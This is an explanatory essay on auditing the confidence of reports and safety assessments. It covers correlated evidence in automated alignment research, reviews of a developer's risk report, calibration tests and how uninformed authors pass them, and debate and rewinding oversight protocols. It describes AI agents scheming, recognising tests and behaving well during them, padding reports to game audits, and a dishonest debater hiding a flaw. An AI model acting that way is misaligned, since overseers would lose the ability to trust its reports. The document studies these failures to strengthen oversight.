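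| What the argument needs | Counts treated as independent | Shared sensors included |
|---|---|---|
| At least one count is right | 98.4% | 93.4% |
| Both counts are right | 76.6% | 81.6% |

Leaving out the sensors makes the argument look stronger than it is if it needs only one count to be right, and weaker than it is if it needs both. In the first case, the real chance of failure is 6.6%, about four times the 1.6% calculated by assuming the counts are independent.

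The main difficulty is getting the numbers. If nobody has measured how often the counts are wrong when the sensors fail, which may be the case, the auditor has to guess and then check whether other plausible guesses change the answer. The tables can also become unmanageably large, since a conclusion that depends on 20 premises in an arbitrary way needs more than a million rows. A simple rule such as "all must be true" avoids this.

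### How correct research can produce an overconfident safety assessment

Bowkis, Buhl and two colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) that shared errors could undermine plans to automate AI safety research. In the plan they examine, AI agents do a growing share of the research on alignment, which aims to make AI systems reliably do what people intend. Each generation of agents helps researchers estimate the probability that the next is not scheming, or strategically pursuing a hidden objective. Bowkis and colleagues call this estimate an overall safety assessment.

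Even if the agents doing the research are not scheming, the assessment can be wrong in two ways. Individual papers may contain errors that reviewers miss. Or each paper may be correct, including about its own uncertainty, but whoever combines them may misjudge how the uncertainties are related.

Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each provide evidence that the next agent is not scheming. Treating the papers as independent makes scheming look unlikely. But if all ten assume the same theory of how AI agents behave, and that theory may be wrong, the true probability of scheming is much higher.

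The example has no numbers, but invented ones show how large the effect could be. Suppose the agent is 50% likely to be scheming before anyone reads the papers. Each paper has a 90% chance of a favourable result if the agent is safe and a 50% chance if it is scheming. Ten independent favourable results multiply the odds that the agent is safe by 1.8^10 ≈ 357, which reduces the probability of scheming to 0.3%. Now suppose there is a 10% chance that the shared theory is wrong, in which case a scheming agent would get favourable results as often as a safe one. The same ten papers then leave a 9.3% probability of scheming, and more papers based on the same theory could not bring it below 9.1%.

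Human researchers share assumptions too, and reviewers share biases, but Bowkis and colleagues give several reasons why these problems may be worse in automated research. Copies of an agent have the same weights and training, so their errors may be more correlated than those of different people. Developers train agents to produce work that people approve of, so the remaining errors will tend to be ones that people don't notice. Agents may also make mistakes that no human would make, or use arguments that people can't follow. And they can produce so much research that reviewers have less time for each paper and more possible connections to consider.

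These connections can be hard to find. Bowkis and colleagues point out that a group of papers can be dependent even if no two of them are correlated. For example, consider three facts about two fair coin tosses, namely the first result, the second result, and whether they match. Any two of these facts are independent, but together they determine the third. Dependence can also appear suddenly if a new agent gains an ability that many earlier papers had assumed it would lack.

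The paper's argument that correlated errors could make an assessment overconfident is sound, as the arithmetic shows. The paper also claims that AI research will be more correlated than human research. This is plausible but still needs testing, because the paper does not measure how correlated the errors of research agents are.

### Remedies and replies

As a remedy, Bowkis and colleagues suggest borrowing Bayesian networks from safety engineering, where researchers have proposed using them to map how pieces of evidence depend on each other. They also suggest reducing the number of pieces of evidence. An agent could select the most important papers, but people would then have to trust its selection. It could instead produce a few new studies that capture what the whole body of research found. A separate agent would then try to predict the original conclusions from these studies alone, and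 its success would show how much of the original findings the studies had preserved.

They also propose testing whether agents can forecast sets of related events, which would show how well the agents combine correlated evidence. In another proposed test, one team prompts an agent to hide errors in a collection of papers, and a second team tries to find the errors with AI help. Existing methods for supervising AI by breaking a problem into parts, including debate between AI systems, still lack a satisfactory way to combine correlated probabilities.

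One reply from supporters of automated alignment research is that evaluating alignment research is substantially easier than producing it, especially with AI assistance, as Jan Leike and colleagues, then at OpenAI, argued in 2022. This is a good answer for code and experiments with clear results. It is weaker for what many experiments jointly imply, because experts may disagree about that even after reading all of them.

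Another reply is that the plan proceeds in small steps, but this does not protect against a mistaken assumption that every generation of agents inherits. Small steps may still help with the new research needed at each step, because the older agents may be able to do it if each generation is only slightly more capable than the last.

Some optimists expect training on a growing range of tasks, mostly ones with checkable answers, to improve agents' judgement on tasks without such answers. Bowkis and colleagues cite a 2026 interview with Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, for this view. They accept that models have become good at some tasks without clear answers, such as writing, but attribute this to people being able to recognise and reward good writing.

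Science has also usually corrected its errors over time, despite researchers' shared biases. Bowkis and colleagues agree, but argue that a mistaken safety assessment could lead a company to deploy a dangerous system before anyone finds the mistake. Their argument is weaker if early failures would be small and visible enough to learn from.

Automation could even reduce the correlation between errors if developers used it to commission, say, ten studies based on ten different theories, which would be expensive with human teams. Agents with the same training might still share errors across all ten, but a single mistaken theory would do less damage.

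### METR's review of a real safety assessment

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, contains a real overall judgement of this kind. Anthropic argues in the section on misalignment that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models acting against their developers' intentions is low. The argument has eight main claims, several with subclaims, and many of them use words such as "unlikely" and "somewhat likely".

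Claim 3 is that unknown severe misalignment affecting a model's behaviour pervasively is "very unlikely". It has four subclaims, which draw on experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately adversarial training, the training of the current models, and an alignment assessment. Two of the subclaims are that such misalignment is "unlikely", and two that it is "somewhat unlikely". Together they can reasonably support a stronger conclusion if their evidence is at least partly separate, but not if they share a serious flaw. For example, if models recognise tests and behave well during them, that could distort both the current assessment and the experience with earlier models. Anthropic lists among the argument's limitations that models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

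Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models and their risks. They describe their October review as relatively lightweight. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, without the wider access that Anthropic later announced for independent evaluators. Anthropic could veto or redact the review, but it made no redactions, and METR says its conclusions did not change during the publication process.

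Jurkovic and colleagues' best guess was that the risk was indeed low as of July 2026. But they based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities rather than on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

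The reviewers therefore agreed with the conclusion but rejected much of the support for it. If risk is low mainly because current models can't do enough damage, that reason weakens as capabilities improve, and the argument that the next model is low-risk has to rely more on safeguards.

METR (2026) had reached a similar verdict in May, when it reviewed Anthropic's February argument that catastrophic risk from its models automating research and development was very low. METR agreed with the conclusion but found Anthropic's evidence for it inadequate. A survey of how staff used the model had too few respondents and poorly framed questions, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative. METR agreed because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model, and would probably have disagreed if it had relied only on Anthropic's evidence.

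Reviewers can check whether the evidence supports the stated confidence in "low risk", and whether that evidence would have looked different if the risk had been high. This cannot show whether "low risk" was calibrated, and neither could a year without a catastrophe, which would be likely whether the annual risk was 0.1% or 5%.

The October agreement also adds less evidence than a second independent estimate would, because METR and Anthropic relied on the same document. METR had much more non-public data for its later *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covered another section. METR again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but thought it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

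## Reports written to pass the audit, and adversarial checking

An author who knows how the audit works can write a report that scores well but gives readers little information. If a developer trains an AI author on audit scores, the AI can learn to do the same without intending to deceive, because training favours whatever raises the score.

### Looking calibrated without being informative

An author can hide overconfidence by padding the report with trivial true claims, or avoid calibration error by giving every claim the same confidence. Mixing strong and weak claims under one label is harder to notice. If an author labels 200 claims "80%" when 100 are certain and 100 are only 60% likely, about 160 will be true and the report will look calibrated, but readers will trust half of the claims too much. *Calibrated Forecasting and Persuasion* (2024) studies an informed expert who has to pass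 a calibration test. The expert can pass with truthful forecasts, but may benefit more from forecasts that are right on average and less informative than truthful ones.

Errors can also build up where the audit misses them. No sample can include the invented report's 60 uncheckable claims, and the checker will miss some kinds of error more than others. Training on audit results would remove the errors that auditors catch and leave the rest, much as Bowkis and colleagues expect of training on human approval. A developer could check for this by comparing successive versions of the author. If audit scores improve while the author makes more uncheckable claims, or states them more confidently, the improvement may not be real.

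### The Foster–Vohra theorem

Foster and Vohra (1998) proved in *Asymptotic Calibration* that a forecaster who knows nothing about the weather can pass a calibration test whatever the weather does. Each day the forecaster states a probability of rain and then sees whether it rained. The forecaster has to randomise, because otherwise an adversary who could predict the forecasts could make it rain exactly when the forecast was below 50%.

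Foster and Vohra (2011), in *Calibration*, sketch a short proof that treats forecasting as a game against an opponent called Nature, who chooses the weather. If Nature has to announce its strategy first, including the odds of any random choices, the forecaster can work out each day's probability of rain, round it to the nearest figure on a fixed list (0%, 10%, 20% and so on), and be nearly calibrated in the long run. The minimax theorem for two-player games implies that the order of announcement makes no difference if both players can randomise. So the forecaster also has a random strategy that does as well against every sequence of weather, without knowing Nature's plan.

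The theorem means that a good calibration record does not prove expertise. In *Calibeating*, Foster and Hart (2022) give the example of a place where it rains every other day. One forecaster alternates between 100% and 0% and is always right, while another says 50% every day. Both are calibrated, but the first has a Brier score of 0 and the second has a score of 0.25. Foster and Hart conclude that experts should be tested by the Brier score.

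They also show that anyone who keeps a record can improve on an uncalibrated forecaster by replacing each forecast with the frequency of rain on earlier days that had the same forecast. In the long run, this lowers the Brier score by the whole calibration error, whatever the weather. A reader with many audited reports by one author could correct that author's stated confidence in the same way.

### Which tests an ignorant forecaster can pass

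Foster and Vohra's survey describes a 2003 theorem by Alvaro Sandroni that covers any test, however clever, that gives a verdict after a fixed number of forecasts and outcomes. If a forecaster who knows the true probabilities passes such a test at least 95% of the time, an ignorant forecaster can also pass it at least 95% of the time. Keeping the test secret doesn't help, because a random choice among such tests is itself a test of this kind.

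Penalties don't screen out ignorant experts who can pass a test as often as informed ones. In *A nonmanipulable test*, Olszewski and Sandroni (2009) consider a contract that pays an expert for a theory and imposes a larger penalty if the theory fails. If the payment is 1, the penalty is 3 and the test wrongly fails 5% of informed experts, an informed expert expects 1 − 0.05 × 3 = 0.85 and accepts the contract. An ignorant expert who can pass 95% of the time expects the same amount and also accepts.

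Olszewski and Sandroni construct a test that avoids the problem. The expert must submit a complete theory at the start, including its forecasts for what would follow events that never happen. No random way of choosing a theory can then guarantee a pass. But they do not claim that an ignorant expert is likely to fail, and they do not recommend the test.

Foster and Vohra's survey covers other ways to keep uninformed forecasters from passing a test. An uninformed forecaster can pass one test only with enough computing power to factor large numbers. Another test identifies which of two experts is informed, provided that one of them is. But if none of the experts knows the truth, they can all pass a comparative test with false forecasts.

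### When the author writes everything at once

The Foster–Vohra theorem does not directly apply to reports, because its forecaster sees each outcome before making the next forecast, while a report's author states every confidence level before the auditor checks anything. If a report's claims were either all true or all false, and the author had no idea which, no set of confidence levels would look calibrated in both cases.

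Unlike a weather forecaster, the author of a report can choose which claims to make. Suppose an author who knows nothing about trams picks a random calendar month for each of 100 tram lines and states, at 92% confidence, that the line did not open in that month. Each claim has an 11 in 12 chance of being true, whatever the real dates. The author is calibrated at high confidence, and the expected Brier score is 0.076, less than half the invented report's 0.171.

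A reader would notice 100 sentences like that, but vaguer claims with the same defect ("costs stayed below a billion") are easier to miss. The auditor can compare the report's score with what someone with no knowledge of the subject would have scored on the same claims. For the tram months both scores are 0.076, so the author has shown no knowledge of the subject. A client can prevent much of this by setting the questions that the report must answer.

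### Calibration measures that reward honesty

*Truthfulness of Calibration Measures* (2024) began the systematic study of whether forecasters who know the true probabilities get the best expected score by stating them. Under most calibration measures, they do not. Hartline, Hu and Wu show in *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (2025) that, under previously known measures, replacing every forecast with the average forecast never increases the measured error and often reduces it.

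The reason is chance variation. Suppose half of a long report's claims are 90% likely and half are 50% likely, and the auditor checks 120 at random. An honest author's claims fall into two groups of about 60, each with its own chance error. An author who says 70% every time has one group of 120, in which more of the chance error cancels out.

Hartline and colleagues' measure, the averaged two-bin calibration error, removes this advantage. For each possible cut-off between 0% and 100%, the auditor divides the claims into those stated below it and those stated at or above it. The auditor adds up the differences between confidence and outcome within each group, squares each total, adds the two squares, and divides by the square of the number of checks. The score is the average of the results over all cut-offs. The usual squared calibration error divides by the size of each group, which makes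 chance errors count for more when there are more groups. The two-bin error doesn't, so chance adds the same expected amount however the author groups the claims.

| Author | Usual squared calibration error | Two-bin error | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest (90% and 50%) | 0.0028 | 0.0014 | 0.17 |
| 70% for everything | 0.0018 | 0.0018 | 0.21 |

In expectation, the uninformative author scores better than the honest one on the usual measure. The honest author scores better on the other two, by only 0.0003 on the two-bin measure but by 0.04 on the Brier score, which is 120 times as much. The two-bin measure is a sound way to report calibration, but an auditor who wants to influence authors should reward them for good Brier scores.

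This solution works for a report written all at once. *Truthful Calibration Measures for Sequential Prediction* (Gokul, Hu and colleagues, 2026) proves that when forecasters see outcomes as they go, no measure can both be perfectly truthful and distinguish calibrated from miscalibrated forecasters in the long run. In the paper's example, a forecaster predicts a block of coin tosses, then a block of events certain not to happen, then a block certain to happen. The honest forecast for each toss is 50%, but the share of heads will differ slightly from that by chance. If more than half the tosses come up heads, the forecaster can say 50% for some of the events that are certain not to happen, until exactly half of the "50%" events have occurred.

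An author with a series of audited reports could repair a poor record in the same way. After making nine errors in 60 plain assertions, the author could add 120 assertions that are certain to be true, which would bring the share of correct ones to 171 out of 180, or exactly 95%. Gokul and colleagues show that the possible gain from such tactics can be made very small. Their measure ignores errors small enough to be due to chance and adds a lightly weighted Brier score.

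Some calibration measures reward underconfidence. *Truthfulness of Decision-Theoretic Calibration Measures* (2025) gives a case in which a forecaster scores better by calling an event that is sure to happen 75% likely, because this reduces the effect of chance variation among events that really are 75% likely. So when an auditor finds underconfidence, the author may have been trying to score better rather than being modest.

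### Defences for the auditor

The author has to finish the report before the auditor draws the sample. An author who could revise it afterwards could correct only the 120 sampled claims and leave the other 220 alone. The auditor should also fix the numbered list of claims before the draw, because the numbering affects which claims the draw selects. The seed for the random number generator can then come from something neither side can predict or control, such as the next day's lottery numbers. If the auditor picks the seed earlier and the author learns it, the author can work out which claims the auditor won't check.

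Importance weights make padding less effective. In the earlier padding example, 100 trivial claims raised the share of true claims from 85% to 92.5%. If the substantial claims carry five points each and the trivial ones carry one, the weighted share is 87.5%, so most of the overconfidence remains visible. The report's author should have no influence over how the points are assigned.

Proper scoring penalizes mislabelling. The author who called both the 60% claims and the certain ones "80%" has an expected Brier score of 0.16, which is worse than the 0.12 expected with honest labels. But proper scoring doesn't correct for the choice of claims, so the auditor also needs the weights and the comparison with someone who knows nothing.

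### How penalties and checking rates trade off

In an inspection game, one player decides whether to break a rule and the other decides whether to pay for a check. Suppose that a plain assertion is worth one unit more to the author than a hedged claim, perhaps because clients prefer reports that sound sure. The auditor checks a share c of the plain assertions and charges a penalty P for each false one found. If the author thinks a claim has a probability e of being false, asserting it plainly pays only when

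c × P × e < 1

To restrict plain assertions to claims that are at least 95% likely, the auditor needs c × P = 20.

| Share of plain assertions checked | Penalty needed |
|---|---|
| 100% | 20 |
| 32% (60 of 190) | 63 |
| 10% | 200 |
| 1% | 2,000 |

In theory, a few checks with a huge penalty deter as well as many checks with a small one, but real checkers make mistakes. The checker in the earlier example caught 90% of false claims and wrongly flagged 5% of true ones. With c × P at 20, the expected penalty for asserting a certainly true claim would be 20 × 0.05 = 1, which cancels the benefit of asserting it, so the author would do best to hedge everything. Lowering c × P to 10.8 restores the 95% threshold. Rechecking every flag before imposing a penalty would help more.

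The auditor has incentives too. Suppose checks are accurate, each one takes two hours, and catching a false assertion saves readers 20 hours. Checking is worthwhile only if more than 10% of plain assertions are false. If the threat of checks keeps the false rate at 5%, the auditor is tempted to stop checking, which would let the author overclaim without being caught.

When neither side can commit in advance, the equilibrium is where the auditor is indifferent about whether to check a plain assertion and the author is indifferent about whether to state a doubtful claim plainly. Suppose 5% of the author's sound assertions are false and 30% of the doubtful ones are. The auditor is indifferent when 10% of plain assertions are false, which happens when one in five is doubtful. With a penalty of 10, the author is indifferent when the auditor checks 33% of plain assertions. Doubling the penalty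 halves the checking rate to 17% but leaves the error rate at 10%, because the error rate depends on the auditor's costs.

An auditor does better by committing publicly to a checking rate, for example in a contract that fixes the number of checks. If the rate is slightly above 33%, the author stops making doubtful assertions and the error rate falls to 5%. The total time spent on checks and lost to missed errors falls from two hours per assertion to about 1.3.

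### The obfuscated-arguments problem

Penalties work only if someone can find the error. For a conclusion that rests on a long argument, the auditor could have a second AI system look for flaws. In a recursive debate, one AI splits its claim into subclaims, its opponent picks one to challenge, and they repeat this until a human can judge the remaining subclaim.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) explains how a dishonest debater can defeat this method. For example, the dishonest debater can claim that a large number is prime when it is the product of two secret primes, then divide the range of possible factors into intervals and claim, for each interval, that it contains no factor. The opponent can run a fast test showing that the number is not prime, so both debaters know that one of these subclaims is false. But finding an interval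 that contains a factor amounts to factoring the number, which neither can do in a reasonable time. The opponent will probably pick an interval that contains no factor, and the dishonest debater will win.

In experiments that Beth Barnes described in 2020, such arguments also arose without anyone designing them. A long report could contain one if its conclusion depends on hundreds of premises that each look fine.

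### Prover–estimator debate

Brown-Cohen and colleagues' remedy is to stop requiring the opponent to find the flaw. One AI, the prover, argues for an answer. The other, the estimator, only assigns probabilities. The debate runs as follows:

1. The prover answers a yes-or-no question, and the estimator gives the probability that the answer is yes. The prover earns a small opening reward that is larger, on average, the more the estimator agrees.
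2. The prover says whether the estimator's latest probability is too high, too low or about right. It also splits the claim into subclaims, with a rule for deciding the claim from the subclaims.
3. The estimator gives a joint probability distribution for the subclaims, which covers every combination of true and false.
4. These new probabilities imply a probability for the original claim. If it differs from the estimator's earlier figure in the direction that the prover named, the prover gains in proportion to the difference. If it differs in the other direction, the prover loses.
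5. The prover chooses one subclaim, and the process repeats with the estimator's probability for it.
6. In the last round, human judgement settles the remaining subclaim, and the prover gains or loses according to how far the estimator was from the truth and in which direction.

The estimator loses whatever the prover gains. The stakes grow each round, so an estimator who misleads early loses more when the inconsistency is discovered.

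Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove two main results, completeness and soundness. Completeness means that if an argument is stable, an honest prover who knows the answers to all its subclaims can secure at least a fixed expected reward, however powerful the estimator is. Soundness means that for any prover there is an estimator, needing only moderately more computing power, that keeps the prover's average reward close to that fixed amount multiplied by the share of questions the prover answers correctly. Soundness doesn't require stability, so this limit also applies to obfuscated arguments.

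Stability limits how fast errors can grow. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim's probability is within ε of the truth, the conclusion's probability is within ρ × ε. Suppose 200 of 300 studies find that a drug works, and the conclusion is that most of them do. A quarter of the 200 would have to be wrong to bring the count down to a tie, so ρ is 4.

### An example with three subclaims

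Suppose a report concludes that the Port Arden tram line covers its running costs. The conclusion depends on three subclaims, about passenger numbers, the average fare and the running costs, and a human can check any one of them. An estimator could give each subclaim a probability of two-thirds and add that exactly one is false, which gives the conclusion a probability of zero. If all three are true, the estimate for each subclaim is off by a third and the estimate for the conclusion is off by one, so ρ is 3. For a debate of this depth, the opening reward is at most 1/9, the consistency check at most 1/3 and the final ruling at most 1.

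| Situation | Opening | Consistency check | Final ruling | Prover's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All true, estimator honest | 0.11 | 0 | 0 | 0.11 |
| All true, estimator says 0%, then two-thirds for each | 0 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| All true, estimator says 0%, then admits the truth | 0 | 0.33 | 0 | 0.33 |
| One false but nobody knows which, prover says yes | 0 | 0 | 0 on average | 0 |

In the second and third rows, the estimator loses more by lying than it saves on the opening reward. In the last row, the prover has hidden a flaw that it cannot find either, so it picks a subclaim and says that two-thirds is too low. The subclaim is true two times in three, when the prover gains 1/3, and false the rest of the time, when it loses 2/3. The prover therefore earns zero on average, but it would have earned 0.11 by admitting that the conclusion was false.

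Suppose the conclusion needs 20 subclaims, all true, and the rewards are still set for a ρ of 3. An estimator can say that exactly one is false and give each a probability of 95%. The honest prover can show only that one estimate is five points too low. It earns 0.05 instead of 0.11, so the estimator gains by lying and a correct argument loses. An honest estimator would give the same probabilities for a 20-part argument with one hidden flaw, so the protocol cannot distinguish the two arguments and rejects both.

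Setting ρ to 20 would allow the correct argument, but the opening reward would shrink to 1/400, and in longer debates the training signal would be no stronger than in ordinary recursive debate. The computation the estimator needs also rises steeply with the number of subclaims per step. The bound includes a factor of 512 for three subclaims and about 10^18 for 20, so an argument with many premises has to be split into stages.

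The protocol first appeared in 2025 with an error in its main theorem. The original definition of stability limited changes in conditional probabilities, meaning the probability of one subclaim given the others. The corrected version of July 2026 limits changes in each subclaim's overall probability. In the tram example, each subclaim has an overall probability of two-thirds, but if the first two are true, the third is certainly false. A condition that covers only small changes in conditional probabilities doesn't apply to such an estimator. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, an outline of how developers might argue that an AI system is safe, relies on the protocol and lists stability among its assumptions.

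Brown-Cohen and colleagues report no experiments, but they recommend that future experiments give the two debaters different roles, ask for explicit probabilities, and update the estimator several times for each update to the prover. It is unknown whether language models trained this way would become more accurate.

### Rewinding the prover

Another weakness of debate is that its guarantees depend on a capable opponent willing to argue against a false answer. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that needs no opponent. A verifier questions a single untrusted AI about work it has already done, restoring it to a saved state before each question. Because the AI can't remember the other questions, it can't adjust one answer to fit another. Freezing a report before drawing the sample similarly prevents the AI from changing its claims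 once it knows which ones will be checked.

The method applies to long computations that draw on many outside judgements, such as human answers to yes-or-no questions. The AI commits to an answer for each judgement and proves that its result follows from those answers, and the verifier checks a few of them at random. This works if the computation is robust, meaning that changing a small share of the answers would not change the result. If more than 10% of the answers must be wrong to produce a false result, 29 random checks will find a wrong answer at least 95% of the time.

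Guan and colleagues tested the protocol on computations that used up to 67 million judgements from a simple classifier of handwritten digits. The verifier consulted the classifier a median of about 76 times. After a one-time preparation, verification was faster than running the computation directly when there were more than about seven million judgements, and took an eighth of the time for the largest computation. This was a proof of concept. It used a classifier in place of human judgement, and the computations were built to be robust.

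Most reports are not computations of this kind, because their conclusions rarely follow from the premises by a fixed rule. A conclusion that needs all 20 of its premises isn't robust either, because one wrong answer overturns it. The guarantee also fails if the AI can store notes where the verifier does not rewind them.

### Correlated subclaims

Bowkis and colleagues, including Irving, who also co-wrote the debate paper, object that existing methods can't properly combine correlated probabilities. Neither protocol fully answers this objection. Prover–estimator debate partly answers it, because the estimator's joint distribution can show that two subclaims are likely to fail together. But that distribution covers only the few subclaims of a single step, so it may leave out an assumption shared by distant parts of an argument.

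The debate also has to end in a question that a human judge can settle. Whether an experiment found deception may be such a question, but a judge can't look up how much the experiment's results reveal about the next model. Finally, the guarantees concern average rewards over many questions, so they give the prover a reason to be honest in general but don't establish that its answer to any particular question is correct, such as whether one new model is safe to deploy.

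## What peer review and replication projects show about spot checks

Researchers have been checking parts of the scientific literature since the 1980s. Their records show how many errors a partial check finds, how many it misses, and how often it raises a false alarm.

### Quotation errors in medical journals

In this research, a quotation error is a claim that misrepresents the source it cites, so a misspelled author's name doesn't count. To measure the error rate, researchers take references from one or more journals and compare each claim with its source. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine* (Baethge and Jergas, 2025) combines 46 such studies covering 32,074 quotations. It leaves out studies that followed quotations of a single paper, because those could give a biased picture.

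An estimated 16.9% of quotations are wrong. About half of these are major errors (8.0% of all quotations), where the source doesn't support the claim at all. For example, a statement about memory in Korsakoff's syndrome cited a source that never mentions the syndrome. Minor errors (7.8%) leave the claim roughly intact, as when a paper wrote "42 patients" but the source had 42 abscesses in 40 patients. Many studies also count it as an error to cite a review instead of the original research, which happens in 5.3% of quotations.

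*Quotation accuracy in medical journal articles* (Jergas and Baethge, 2015), an earlier analysis by the same researchers, put the total at 25.4%. The apparent improvement comes almost entirely from dividing errors by the number of quotations instead of the number of references. Authors quote the average reference about one and a half times, so the new method gives a lower rate, 17.0% for the studies in the 2015 analysis. *Accuracy of cited "facts" in medical research articles* (Mogull, 2017) made a similar correction, which lowered the rate from 24.1% to 14.5%. Baethge and Jergas found no improvement over four decades.

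The average error rate doesn't reliably predict the rate in any one document. Baethge and Jergas calculate that a new study of this kind could plausibly find an error rate from 5% to 46%, and a journal's prestige is a weak indicator of its accuracy. They recommend that editors, reviewers and readers make spot checks, but a small check will often miss serious errors. If 8% of a paper's quotations contain major errors, a random check of ten quotations will miss all of them 43% of the time.

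### Errors planted in manuscripts

Researchers can measure how many errors peer reviewers miss by planting errors in a manuscript, much as Huang and colleagues hid claims with known answers in DeepFact. In *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008) sent the same three papers to 607 reviewers for the *BMJ*, a medical journal. Each paper contained nine major and five minor methodological errors. On average, reviewers found 2.58 of the major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third.

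The error reviewers caught most often was biased randomisation, a flaw in how a trial assigns patients to treatments. Over 60% of the reviewers who rejected a paper reported it, compared with fewer than 40% of those who didn't reject one. A favourable review was therefore partly a sign that the reviewer had missed something.

Schroter and colleagues had randomly assigned the reviewers to a face-to-face course, a self-taught course or no training, and training helped only slightly. Cochrane's *What are the benefits of training peer reviewers?* (2023) reviews ten trials, one of which, with 418 reviewers, measured error detection. On average, trained reviewers found 3.25 of nine errors and untrained reviewers found 2.7. Cochrane has low confidence in even that difference.

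Reviewers may be more accurate when asked specific questions. In *Accuracy in detecting inadequate research reporting by early career peer reviewers*, 119 researchers who had never reviewed a clinical trial each assessed one manuscript with an online tool covering nine features of good reporting. They classified an average of 6.39 features correctly, compared with 5.03 for the journals' usual reviewers and 4.5 expected from random guessing. The comparison with the usual reviewers probably overstates the tool's benefit, because they don't have to comment on every feature. Still, it seems better to ask a checker about each claim separately than to request a general opinion of the report.

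AI reviewers find more planted errors, but the share they catch depends heavily on which errors researchers plant. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, put 100 errors into ten psychology papers. The models caught a first set of errors too easily, so Litvak made harder ones, some by deleting information. The best system, GPT-5.5, then caught 71, and the worst, a commercial tool called Reviewer3, caught 30.

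Together, the 11 systems caught 93 of the 100 errors. Litvak rightly takes this as a strong argument for combining reviewers, but it also shows the limits of doing so. If the systems had missed errors independently, all 11 would have missed the same error only about once in 6,500, but they all missed seven of the 100. All seven were omissions, such as a deleted statement that the paper reported all its measures and exclusions.

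Litvak did not measure false alarms. GPT-5.5 caught 71 errors but made 512 comments, and the 11 systems made 3,641 comments in total. Some of the other comments will have identified real flaws in the original papers, but nobody knows how many.

*Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) describes a similar test with 177 errors in astrophysics papers and 180 in machine-learning papers. One configuration of GPT-5.5 caught 22% of one type of error and 80% of another. Two open models tuned to review machine-learning papers caught less than 3% of the errors even in that field. Litvak points out that nobody knows the mix of errors in real papers, so these rates may not apply to them.

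### statcheck and the GRIM test

A checker can find some errors without consulting a source. A program called statcheck looks for statistical results in a paper and recalculates each p-value, the probability of a result at least that extreme if there were no real effect. For example, it flags "F(1,23) = 4.5, p = .23" because the first three numbers imply a p-value of about .045. The program can check every result it recognises, so there is no need to sample.

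Evaluations of statcheck disagree about how well it works.

| Evaluation | Correct flags | False alarms | Errors missed | Flags that were right | Errors that got a flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schmidt | 29 | 19 | 27 (estimated) | 60% | 52% |
| *Fidelity of Statistical Reporting* | 29 | 5 | 0 | 85% | 100% |

The first row comes from a 2017 postscript to *Sources of false positives and false negatives in the STATCHECK algorithm* (Schmidt, 2016), which reanalyses 1,120 results from a study by statcheck's developers. The second comes from *Fidelity of Statistical Reporting in 10 Years of Cyber Security User Studies* (2020), which compares statcheck with hand coding. *The replication crisis has led to positive structural, procedural, and community changes* cites validation studies in which statcheck flagged more than 83% of errors.

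Much of the disagreement probably involves results the program cannot read. It failed to recognise 435 of Schmidt's 1,120 results. If 5% of those were wrong, the rate Schmidt estimated for the whole set, they would account for about 22 of the 27 missed errors. Leaving out the unrecognised results would raise the share of errors flagged from 52% to about 85%. The cybersecurity evaluation covers only complete results, so it provides little evidence about this problem.

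Böschen (2024), in *statcheck is flawed by design and no valid spell checker*, shows that statcheck easily misses results. It misses a result if a semicolon replaces the comma before the p-value, or if an effect size appears between the test statistic and the p-value. Böschen developed a rival tool, but anyone can repeat these tests. When statcheck reports no problems, the user has to find out how many results it read before treating the paper as clean. In *Statistical reporting inconsistencies in experimental philosophy*, statcheck recognised results in only 174 of 220 papers. After the researchers removed one outlier, 67 of the other 173 had at least one apparent inconsistency.

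The GRIM test checks whether a reported average is arithmetically possible. *Tools of the data detective* gives the example of 25 people who rate their mood from 1 to 7, with a reported mean of 6.98. The ratings must add up to a whole number, but 174 ÷ 25 is 6.96 and 175 ÷ 25 is 7.00, so no set of answers gives 6.98.

The test's power depends on the sample size. With 25 people, only a quarter of two-decimal means are possible, so a mean that is wrong at random fails 75% of the time. With 80 people, it fails 20% of the time. *Statistical heartburn* explains that means given to two decimals can fail only if the sample is smaller than 100. False alarms should be rare, but a correct mean can fail if some people skipped the question and the paper gives only the total number of participants. The same arithmetic works on claims in a report. If the author states that 63% of 25 residents supported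 the Port Arden tram line, the figure is wrong, because 15 residents would be 60% and 16 would be 64%.

Automated screens can also produce false but alarming results. The first version of *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026) reported an automated audit of 50 survey papers on language models, in which 17.0% of the citations led to nothing. The result did not hold up on re-examination, and the current version withdraws it. An auditor should check a few randomly chosen flags by hand before publishing an error rate from a screen.

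### The SCORE programme

SCORE (Systematizing Confidence in Open Research and Evidence) is the nearest large precedent for auditing confidence across many claims. DARPA, the US defence research agency, funded it, and 865 researchers took part, according to the Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026). They took claims from 3,900 papers published in 62 social and behavioural science journals between 2009 and 2018. People and machines then scored how likely claims were to replicate, meaning that a new study of the same question with new data would find the same thing. Other teams replicated a small share of the claims to test the scores.

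*Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues, 2026, in *Nature*) reports the replications of 274 claims from 164 papers. Of these claims, 151 (55.1%) replicated, meaning that the replication found a statistically significant result with the same pattern as the original. Another 24 gave a significant result with an opposing pattern, and most of the rest showed no significant effect. When each paper counts once, the success rate is 49.3%, so papers with several tested claims did better than average.

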